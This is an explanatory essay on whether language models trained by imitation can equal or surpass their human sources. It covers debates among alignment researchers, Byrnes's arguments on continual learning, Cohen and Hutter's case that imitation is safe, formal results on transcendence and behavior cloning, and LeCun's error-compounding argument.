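Christiano distinguished between a model that does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person will say and one that does that thinking by predicting what a person will say. The loss alone doesn't show which is happening. As a test, he suggested asking the model to predict how a news story turns out, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. Christiano thought that each method was smarter in some ways, but that copying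 human steps seemed the most useful for most economically relevant work. The difficulty of prediction would then explain less of why language models are useful, at least for models far from the limit. He expected AI to transform the world well before models approached that limit.

### Kulveit's objections and Yudkowsky's answer

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, called the comparison with being human a type error, because being a human isn't a task with a score. It can be turned into one, since brains work partly by predicting their own sensory input, but then it has no upper limit either. Kulveit's example was a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. That work requires a brain to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions, as recorded by a complicated set of detectors and computers. He argued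 that, with unlimited resources, predicting one's senses and predicting the internet both amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood.

Finding a task that only one of two systems can do is also not enough to rank them. Kulveit observed in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that his phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, but this doesn't make the phone smarter than him. Similarly, humans would fail to match GPT-4 at predicting internet text, though GPT-4 would fail at living as a human. He compared the model to Amazon's recommendation system, which would choose products for a hundred million customers better than any single person could, though a person who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer.

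His other objection is that brains and networks have limited resources, so they develop the skills that reduce their errors most for the computation used. To show that setting a hard task doesn't produce a capable system, he offered a fellow commenter a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made them any smarter. The commenter said no, but reported predicting their own sensory input rather well during those five minutes in a quiet room, and even better with their eyes closed.

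That commenter, defending Yudkowsky, argued that training changes a GPT whenever it predicts badly, while nobody operates on a person's brain after each mistake. Kulveit answered that the visual cortex also adjusts itself when its predictions fail. Both were describing learning, but the remark about closed eyes supports Kulveit's position more. A brain in a dark room has low prediction error because there is little to predict, so even success at an open-ended task can mean very little.

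Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed GPT's task was harder than every task a brain could be seen as performing. He meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", and he was arguing against the ceiling claim. Kulveit also rejected that claim, but still thought parts of the essay gave poor reasons for rejecting it.

Yudkowsky's clarification does not support the difficulty claim, because, conversely, being GPT-4 was not enough to do what a human does.

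### Where the difficulty goes

Kulveit's point about effort partly explains why a difficult prediction task may not produce a useful system, but this can have several separate causes, which have different remedies.

Some of the difficulty may come from a part of the loss that no network we could build would remove. In the padded version of rock-paper-scissors, all of the difficulty comes from this part. Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) gives a more realistic possible example, in which a network with frozen weights has to imitate someone who keeps learning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that training would do much to improve predictions of very hard sequences when there is "a sea of easier sequences" to improve on. Training might repurpose parts of the network that rarely help, and a network trained on the same random string several times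 could simply memorise it.

In other cases, as with the hashes, the ability would fit in the network, but partial progress barely lowers the loss, so training has no useful gradient to follow. Likewise, in rock-paper-scissors, a network that somehow decrypted one move in a million, and made a confident prediction for that move alone, would lower its average loss by only 0.0000016 bits.

A network may also improve its predictions by learning things that apply only to the agent or data it is trained on. Examples include the ape's dislike of one keeper, an author's pet phrases, and the standard footer of a website. One commenter imagined a model that has seen people list the primes in order and can supply the next few without having learned what a prime is. Its predictions are correct, but it would be no help with a number that wasn't on the list.

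The equal weighting of tokens matters even when the useful knowledge is general and the network could learn it. Suppose one token in a thousand in a collection of medical notes states a diagnosis, and that learning more medicine would cut the loss on that token from 4 bits to 1. The average loss would fall by 0.003 bits. Learning the clinic's punctuation and abbreviations might cut the loss on each of the other 999 tokens by 0.01 bits, which would lower the average more than three times as much. If the network has the capacity to learn only one of these, training favours the punctuation and abbreviations. A larger network can learn both. The commenter who raised the equal weighting thought that tests built around human interests greatly underestimate models like GPT-4, because GPT-4 rivalled people at the things they care about even though its training gave those things no special weight.

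Mistakes that ruin behaviour can also add very little to the loss. Suppose a real chimpanzee never lets go of a branch while climbing, but an imperfect network gives letting go a 1% probability at each grip. This adds only 0.0145 bits per grip to the network's loss, yet a robot that samples from it has a 63% chance of falling within 100 grips. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay attributed a similar argument to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so halving the error rate only doubles the length of text that the model can keep correct. The formula leaves no room for correcting errors. That is reasonable for a fall from a tree but less so for writing, where a model can correct an earlier mistake. Another commenter reported that language models already did this when they wrote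 out their reasoning.

Finally, a network may have the ability without showing it in its samples, as with Yudkowsky's actress. Similarly, the robot chose at random although its network had learned where the figs usually were. Moving a note from the end of the record to the beginning was enough to fix this. But changing the prompt or the sampling won't help the player of padded rock-paper-scissors, because its network never learned to decrypt anything.

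## Which parts of an agent's thinking can be learned from its outputs

A programmer who fixes a bug leaves a changed line of code and perhaps a short comment. The file doesn't record the wrong guesses that came before the fix, or the years of practice that made the programmer good at guessing. A network trained on the file has to learn to get from the bug to the fix, but its method may have little in common with the programmer's. People disagree about how much of the missing thinking a network can recover and whether it needs to.

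### Copying a person's steps

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano distinguishes thinking in order to predict a person from thinking by predicting one. Suppose a model has to forecast a jury's verdict. If it thinks in order to predict, it might combine everything it has learned about such trials in a single forward pass and give "guilty" a high probability. If it thinks by predicting, it might write out what a careful observer would say: the main witness changed her story and the other evidence is thin, so the jury will probably acquit. The model chose each word as a likely continuation, but together the words make an argument. According to Christiano, the copied steps reach correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when a person takes them.

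His news-story test compares a model's direct forecast with one it reaches by simulating a person's reasoning. He expected the direct forecast to be better in some ways, because models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

A fair comparison has to use events from after the model's training text ends, or the direct answer might be recalled from training. It also has to account for extra computation. If the imagined person reasons for 300 tokens, the model runs 300 more forward passes before it answers, and those might help regardless of what the tokens are. An experimenter could check this by having the model write 300 irrelevant tokens before answering. Christiano thought that for a model close to perfect prediction, the human steps would offer only a tiny bit of extra computation.

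### Thought beneath the words

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) claims that words expose only the surface of human thought. For example, a chess player may explain a move by writing that the knight looked badly placed, without being able to say how they recognised this. A dataset can include the move and the explanation, but not the thinking that led the player to see the knight as badly placed. On this view, nobody can build a powerful system by imitating human thoughts, because too much human thinking is hidden.

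The claim in *AGI Ruin* is about systems that copy human thinking, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's later essay, which argues that prediction rewards working out what the speaker was thinking. A network that infers hidden thoughts is thinking in order to predict, which is different from copying them. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky agreed with a reader that his point concerned safety. He accepted that training on human thoughts can produce a powerful system, but expected that in the limit the system would be an optimiser that works out how to imitate people and does not think like a person.

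Christiano replied to the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He found the claim about hidden thought "fairly plausible" but "not at all obvious". Developers can also use methods between copying individual reasoning steps and training only on final results. He thought five years of progress in language models had raised the odds to something like 50-50 that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world.

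He also argued that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, even if language is a "uselessly shallow shadow" of thought, because the feedback comes so quickly. Frequent corrections can make up for how little each one reveals. For example, a network predicting a 1,000-token proof gets a correction at every token, while one trained only on whether its finished proof is valid gets a single result, with no indication of which of its thousand choices was wrong.

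An imitator can learn a hidden process from outputs only if other processes would have produced different outputs. Suppose one chimpanzee turns left because it smells figs and another because it went left yesterday. If the figs are on the left in every recording, the two behave identically, and a network trained to predict their movements has the same loss whichever rule it learns. If someone moved the figs to the right, only the first chimpanzee would turn right. A larger and more varied record would distinguish the two rules, which is one reason to expect imitating the whole internet to reveal more about the processes behind the text than imitating any single author.

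In the later discussion, Christiano said that the language models of the time mostly seemed to think by imitating people. People could get them to solve a problem much more easily by having them imitate a person solving it than by setting up a text whose continuation depended on the solution. He and Yudkowsky agreed that this would eventually change, but not on when. Another participant expected the change to come before a model could infer facts about human brains from, say, their evolutionary history, but couldn't turn this into a checkable milestone.

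### Byrnes on learning that takes years

Some hidden thinking takes far longer than choosing a chess move. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it by default. If a user explains a subject to a language model in one conversation, the model normally retains none of it in the next.

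Byrnes's March 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* is about learning that goes beyond recollection. Such learning gives a system new ways of understanding the world, builds on what it learned before, and finds things that nobody has demonstrated to it. A person learns this way by changing their brain. Someone who spends a month on a new subject writes differently at the end because their brain has changed, but the text they write does not record that change.

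Byrnes illustrates the problem with two programs. The first, a deep Q network, starts with random weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million rounds. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It is trained to predict the first program's moves from the complete record of that program's progress. An engineer then freezes the transformer's weights, as companies usually do before people use a language model, and lets it play by sampling moves from its predictions.

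The transformer may well play like the deep Q network at some recorded stage. Byrnes denies that it would go on improving for another ten million moves and arrive at strategies far better than any it had seen, as the deep Q network could. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. The deep Q network improves because every update changes its weights, and later updates build on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those updates in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes during a forward pass.
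3. Activations can mimic a few updates, but Byrnes considers it impossible in practice for them to mimic millions.
4. The only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out. If an engineer adds code that does this, the improvement comes from that code, and the system is no longer learning by imitation alone.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation would succeed. It could consider every possible program, identify the deep Q network's learning procedure as the one that best explains the record, and keep running it. Training a transformer searches only the functions its forward passes can compute, so at best it finds the one that most closely approximates the learner.

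Byrnes then applies this to a person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today. It can also imitate Joe after a month spent studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, because many people who know category theory have written about it. He thinks it can't imitate the way Joe changes as he learns, at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a field that appears nowhere in the training text. He sees much less difference between the model and a person over a single minute, since people can't form many new concepts in a minute either.

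One commenter argued that the essay blames imitation for a limit of the transformer. In one forward pass, a transformer with D layers can carry out at most a number of learning steps proportional to D, however much text it is given, even if it was trained by reinforcement learning. Byrnes agreed that his argument supports a broader claim that also covers reinforcement learning. If he is right, the imitator can't learn because its weights are frozen. Imitation matters here because a record of someone's behaviour doesn't include the procedure that changed their brain.

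### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Another of Byrnes's thought experiments has no second program. A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and nothing that depends on it. Its weights are then frozen, and one or more linear algebra textbooks are put into its context window, the text it can see while it works. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the textbooks don't address, or develop the subject further.

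His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A typical sentence in such a book states that performing a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. A reader who knows none of these terms learns nothing from the sentence, because it connects one unknown thing to another. A student would also be lost on the first day, but after some weeks of study she understands the sentence because her brain has changed. The model's weights, by contrast, do not change between the first token and the last.

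Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes thinks his prediction fits what people observe of actual models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models do worse on unusual private codebases whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere online. These observations support the prediction only weakly. Companies would buy data even if models learned well from context, since built-in knowledge is convenient, and human newcomers struggle with such codebases too.

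Ordinary tasks are a poor test of Byrnes's view. One commenter worried that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have persuaded him that a transformer could never do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which includes getting to know a new codebase. Byrnes replied that such work only counts as learning for a human, and that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimated would take a century of reading day and night, could do it by recombining what they already knew. That may be so, but then success at programming can't be evidence against his view, and only something like the linear algebra experiment could be.

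### Whether notes can do the work of learning

The first reply to Byrnes is that the model doesn't have to do all its learning inside one forward pass. It can write notes to itself, such as where to look first when a certain bug reappears, and read them later. A commenter who made this argument also compared the context to a second set of weights. A transformer stores the intermediate results that each layer computes for each token, and can use them when processing later tokens. If an early passage explains what a matrix is, the stored results might help the model process later passages much as updated weights would.

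Byrnes answered that only later layers can use the stored results. What layer 7 computes at the 12th token can influence layer 8 at the 72nd token, but not layer 4. So the early layers always start from something close to the raw text, and the number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another. For example, if working out each new concept takes ten layers and each concept depends on the one before, a 100-layer network can work out only ten concepts in a forward pass. It could not reach eigenvectors if they were the twelfth.

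The commenter accepted that this limit holds within a single pass but pointed out that sampling removes it. The last layer's result determines a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layers of computation in sequence. After working out the tenth concept, the model could explain it in simple terms, and the next pass could start from that explanation.

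Another participant noted that this channel is narrow because each step reduces the network's whole internal state to one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, and the next pass has to rebuild everything else from the text.

Byrnes replies that each forward pass has to process the notes from scratch. The model's own notes are just more input text, so the textbooks and notes together amount to one longer textbook. The model has a single forward pass in which to process all of it and produce a useful next token. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors within one pass to a network that was never trained on linear algebra, then the model can't write such a textbook for itself either. Byrnes thinks a person's notes work only because she has been learning all along, and that they would save her little time if she could send them back to herself before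 she began to study.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a good enough explanation could exist. One clearly does for some tasks, such as factoring 3233. A model that writes "not 2, not 3, not 5" needs only one division at each step and never has to understand the whole calculation. Byrnes agrees that a model can carry out any computation this way, by following rules it doesn't understand, but he thinks it's unrealistic to develop a new field like this. The doubtful cases are in between, where a concept might be expressible in familiar terms, but at greater length. A model that knows arithmetic could read "eigenvector" as a list of numbers that a certain procedure only multiplies by a constant. But if each concept is defined using two earlier ones, spelling out a concept at the tenth level takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic terms.

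The commenter still found it plausible that such explanations exist for some near-future model. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write notes suited to its own early layers, try many explanations of the same idea, and notice when one isn't working. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that models might never learn it by predicting text. He also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts and many easy discoveries left.

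Byrnes's rejoinder is convincing about ideas that no text could convey in one pass, but he hasn't shown that the ideas in a new field are of this kind. Thousands of people have learned such a field from its inventors' notes, though their brains all changed as they read. We would need an experiment like the one he describes to find out how much of that change is necessary to understand the notes.

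### Attempts to imitate a learner

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on records of another program learning. Byrnes thinks the papers he has read on it confuse learning what the teacher discovered with learning how to make such discoveries. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video game boss's weak point may then beat the boss in five minutes without having learned how to find weak points. Byrnes proposes ending the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play, then checking whether the imitator goes on to surpass everything it saw. A commenter offered a published graph as an example of an imitator doing this, then agreed that he had misread it. The imitator had improved faster than its teacher, but it had probably trained on later stages of the teacher's progress that the graph left out.

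Byrnes suggested a similar test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. A transformer would train on AlphaZero's development from a rating of zero to 2500, about grandmaster level. It would then have to keep improving to 3500 with its weights frozen and without playing itself. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent is expected to score 99.7% of the available game points. Byrnes is sure that the transformer would fail to reach 3500.

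Another commenter got a small positive result with an informal program in which a network imitates a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 rounds and kept learning successfully up to the 100th. This shows that a network with fixed weights can imitate a learner for more rounds than it trained on. However, the network was of an older type that carries a memory from step to step, and the strategy only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than reproducing millions of changes to another network's weights.

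### Cohen's argument that a good imitator does what humans do

If outputs leave out much of what makes an agent capable, an imitator may be weaker than the agent but also more predictable. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system that imitates humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, but training pushes an advanced imitator to be hard to tell from one.

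This resembles the ceiling claim, but it is compatible with the factoring example, in which a perfect imitator outdoes the list's author, because the network sees different things in the two cases. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an earlier post by Cohen, proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and recordings, and training a system to predict what they type. The system would see roughly what the people see, in the same order, so it would rarely have to infer something they already knew. That removes the main reason it would need abilities beyond theirs.

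Even then, the imitators might accomplish more than the people. Cohen hoped they could run much faster than a human thinks, and in large numbers. A copy that works 100 times as fast as the person does a year's work in under four days, even though the person could do every step. Indistinguishable behaviour limits what the system would choose to do in each situation, but not how much it gets done.

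A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that an imitator might exceed human ability before it had learned to imitate well. Networks may learn a general method before they learn its exceptions. If planning is simpler to learn than planning with all of a person's habits and limits, the network could for a time plan better than any human. Cohen replied that a predictor that assumed unlimited planning would soon mispredict what people do, so training would eliminate it. The commenter called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it applied to real networks, which learn less systematically than the ideal predictor Cohen had in mind.

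Others doubted that imitators could compete. One pointed out that an imitator has to reproduce a person's irrelevant quirks, such as being reminded of something by a picture, while a system that trains on results can ignore whatever doesn't affect those results. Cohen accepted that training on results takes far less data and intelligence than imitation for chess, which requires no model of people. He thought the two would be about equally hard for tasks that depend on how people reason, because an imitator only has to model people in the situations they actually meet, while a planner also has to predict how they would respond to plans it never carries out.

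Byrnes objects that pure imitation carries a "horrific capability tax". A human can work alone on a problem for years and keep getting better at it, but if Byrnes's argument about continual learning is right, a frozen imitation of that human can't, and so it lacks the ability that matters most for research. Developers could keep updating the weights by some other procedure, but then the safety argument no longer applies. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man player begins by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then continues to learn by reinforcement learning on the score, it will soon stop being kind.

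Byrnes made this objection to a safety plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. The plan's author replied that he meant better algorithms, which would train only to imitate but would imitate faithfully over longer periods, and so learn as people do. Byrnes doubted that any purely imitative method could do this. While the person is still working, the network can train on each new day's record, but it learns of each discovery only after the person has made it. Once the person stops, there are no new outputs to imitate, so any further change to the weights must come from another source.

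## Mathematical results on when an imitator equals, trails or beats its sources

If a network learns to predict its sources perfectly, simple arithmetic gives its performance, which depends on how the records mix the sources and how the user samples from the network. Other proofs cover networks that have learned imperfectly, whose small errors can grow over a long task.

### A perfect copy of several sources

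Zhang and colleagues consider a dataset of inputs and outputs from k experts, such as positions and moves from k chess players. For each position x, someone picks one of the players uniformly at random and records that player's move y. If player i chooses y with probability fᵢ(y | x), the dataset as a whole follows the average of the players' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

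A reward r(x, y) measures how good each move is, though the model never sees it during training. R(f) is the average reward that a player or model f earns over a set of test positions. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it reaches the minimum loss. Zhang and colleagues speak of transcendence when the trained model, f̂, earns more than the best player:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

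Their Proposition 1 is that this can't happen if the user samples directly from the model's probabilities:

1. The loss is at its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so f̂ = f̄.
2. The expected reward in a position is the sum of each move's probability times its reward. Averaging the players' probabilities therefore averages their rewards.
3. The same holds across all test positions, so R(f̂) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k.
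4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it.

The ceiling claim is true in this setting, and the limit is lower than the claim suggests. A perfect imitator is worse than the best player unless all the players are equally good.

This doesn't contradict the factoring example, because fᵢ(y | x) describes what follows x in a person's records, which may differ from what the person could do if shown x. In the list containing "3233, 53, 61", the right factors always follow the product, so the list's author counts as a perfect factoriser under this definition. A model that matches the list therefore has not transcended anyone. So Proposition 1 supports the ceiling claim only where the people saw the same input as the model before they acted, as chess players do.

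The proposition also requires every player to be equally likely to supply the move in every position. Suppose one player finds the best move in 90% of openings and 50% of endgames, and another does the reverse. If both contribute equally everywhere, the model finds the best move 70% of the time, the same as each player's average over an equal mix of openings and endgames. But if the dataset contains only the first player's openings and the second player's endgames, the model finds it 90% of the time in both and beats both players. Zhang and colleagues mention that transcendence may be possible without this requirement, but leave the analysis to future work. Human writing probably resembles the second dataset to some extent, since people write more about subjects they know.

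### Lowering the sampling temperature

A user can also change how the model samples by setting its temperature. In the usual convention, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, and a temperature near zero leaves only the most probable output.

The chimpanzee goes left 75% of the time, although the food is always on the left. The robot's network learned only by copying the chimpanzee, but at a temperature of 0.5 the robot goes left with probability 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 90%. At a temperature near zero, it always goes left.

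With several sources, lowering the temperature works like a vote. Suppose three chess players find the best move in a position with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and each has a different favourite mistake:

| | Best move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Imitator, temperature 1 | 0.567 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
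| Imitator, temperature 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Imitator, always taking the top choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the imitator does slightly worse than the two better players, as it must by Proposition 1. At 0.5 it beats them easily, because the players agree on the best move but make different mistakes.

Now suppose that all three sources give the same bad move a probability of 0.6 and the best move 0.4. The imitator plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 31% of the time at 0.5. If it always takes the most likely move, it never plays the best one. Lowering the temperature favours the sources' most common choice, whether or not it is good.

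In Proposition 2, Zhang and colleagues prove the general condition. Sampling from the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the model's top choice does. The proof uses the fact that the model's reward approaches that of its top choices as the temperature approaches zero. Instead of the usual temperature formula, they use exp(q/τ), where q is the probability. At a temperature of 0.5, their formula would give the best move in the table a probability of only 0.437. The proof works with either formula because both lead to the top choice as the temperature approaches zero.

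Two further propositions describe cases that meet this condition. Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who plays perfectly except that, with some probability below 1, they pick an output uniformly at random. If the expert picks at random 90% of the time from 20 legal moves, one of which is best, they still play the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 and each other move with probability 0.045. The model's top choice is therefore always the best move, although the expert usually plays a different one.

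In Proposition 4, each expert plays perfectly in one part of the game and uniformly at random elsewhere. For example, one player might know only the opening, another only the middlegame and a third only the endgame. With 20 legal moves, the best move always has a probability of 1/3 + (2/3)/20 = 0.367 in the mixture, while every other move has 0.033. Always choosing the most probable move gives perfect play here too. The proposition requires test positions from at least two of the three parts, since otherwise the relevant specialist would already be perfect.

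Both propositions assume that mistakes are spread evenly across all possible outputs. Real mistakes cluster because beginners tend to overlook the same threats, so whether a vote helps depends on how much of their error they share. Zhang and colleagues tested this on human chess games. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it could devise solutions no human expert could.

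Even so, removing errors can matter a lot over a whole game. A player who finds the right move 95% of the time plays 40 right moves in a row in only 13% of games. An imitator that always takes the top choice could do it every time, even though the player is capable of finding each of those moves.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Real imitators make errors of their own, which can take them into situations their sources never met, as when a cloned car drifts towards the kerb. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on the resulting loss in performance. The bound grows with the square of the task's length.

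Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and that each step of a task carries a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because it has about an ε chance of going wrong at each step, and a mistake can add to its loss on every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

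For example, suppose a cloned car has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never returns. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, nearly four times as many. If it always returned after one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Both cars predict the expert equally well on the road, but they behave differently off it, where the expert's log has no data.

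DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the missing data:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's log.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the right action.
4. Add the labels to the dataset, train a new imitator on all of it, and repeat.

The imitator now learns what to do on the verge because the expert has labelled pictures taken there. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitators create and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When even the expert can't recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better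 than before. In the paper's experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training. A driving instructor can do this, but nobody can ask millions of internet authors how they would have continued from a language model's mistakes. DAgger's guarantee only limits how far the imitator trails the expert, and the method doesn't give the imitator a better target than the expert's own actions.

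### When a longer task does not make cloning harder

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study how many demonstrations an imitator needs when it is trained with the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. They find that ordinary cloning does better than the older analysis suggested.

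Their argument compares whole runs. Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, it makes no difference which of them is acting. The chance that the imitator departs from the expert's path therefore equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere along the expert's run. The training data come from the expert's runs, so they provide direct evidence about this chance. The imitator can lose reward only if it departs, so its expected shortfall is at most the maximum total reward times this chance.

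With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the maximum total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task appears nowhere in the formula. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of R, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 10,000. If the available reward grows with the length of the task, so does the bound, but in direct proportion and not with the square.

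Foster and colleagues show that the two worst cases combined in the older reasoning can't both occur under these conditions. If an imitator's errors were spread thinly over many runs, its chance of departing from its source at some point in a run would be far higher than its error rate per step. Minimising the logarithmic loss over whole runs keeps this chance low.

The result depends on the imitator using the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and being able to represent the expert exactly. Without shared parameters, the number of candidate policies grows enormously with the length of the task. If even the best available network errs at some rate per step, the guarantee for the classical method, which minimises the number of mistakes, again includes a penalty for length. The logarithmic loss can have a guarantee without this penalty, but only if the network is close to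 the expert over entire runs. If Byrnes is right that frozen weights can't reproduce years of learning, an imitator of a person who learns on the job fails this condition.

Human authors are also not deterministic. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert sometimes chooses at random, the quadratic dependence returns in the worst case. If reward accrues at every step, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total shortfall the same. Questioning the expert during training doesn't help in the worst case. The dependence becomes linear again if no single action can change the eventual reward much.

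The experiments by Foster and colleagues are consistent with this. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow appreciably with the length of the run. It did grow in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex to keep track of longer strings. In every task the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. A network that imitates people may not be able to represent them exactly.

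### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

LeCun (2024) applied the idea of compounding error to language models in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He defined e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and gave the chance that a text of n tokens contains no errors as (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that models that produce one token after another are "doomed", and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct answer falls to 50%, as roughly ln 2 / e. This is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%.

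Miranda accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. His slide for a September 2025 seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

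The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability r. After n steps it is on the right track with probability

r / (e + r) + [e / (e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula, and at e = 1% the model succeeds at a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time. If r is 10% and e is the same, the model is on the right track after 1,000 steps with probability 91%, and making the task longer hardly changes this. Even if r is only 1%, the probability is 50%.

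LeCun's formula gives the chance that no step was wrong, while the second gives the chance that the model is on the right track at the end. A mathematician who crosses out a mistake and finishes the proof correctly fails by LeCun's measure and passes by the other. The second measure is usually better for a user who wants a correct answer, but not for an agent that might delete someone's files halfway through a task, because getting back on track later would not undo the harm.

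LeCun could reply that an answer containing a corrected mistake still belongs to the set of correct answers, so e should count only errors that no continuation could repair. That is a fair reading of his definition, but e is then likely to be much smaller, and may be zero in most places, so the formula can't use the ordinary rate of mistakes as e.

The error rate also varies within a text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and the preceding text nearly determine the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 key tokens and almost none elsewhere, it is correct 82% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with the number of hard decisions, so a project with 1,000 of them would be no better off than before.

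Errors might also do less harm in some kinds of text than in others. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* models code as text in which each part depends mainly on its neighbours, so that an error stays local, and poetry as text in which an early error can spoil the whole. This simplifies how code works, since a wrongly defined function can break code thousands of lines later.

If errors aren't independent, the outcome can also be worse, because a model may treat its own earlier mistake as a fact. A model that plays chess and comments on the game might write that the queen is gone when it is still on the board, and then choose its next moves as if it were gone. In the discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant objected that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't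 show how often models recover.

Measurements suggest that agents sometimes recover from their errors, but not reliably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. It also cites an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps on multi-turn tasks with software tools, and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. A comparison in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) is a reason not to assume that larger models do better, though they may. A model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors that remain in a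 stronger model are harder to see.

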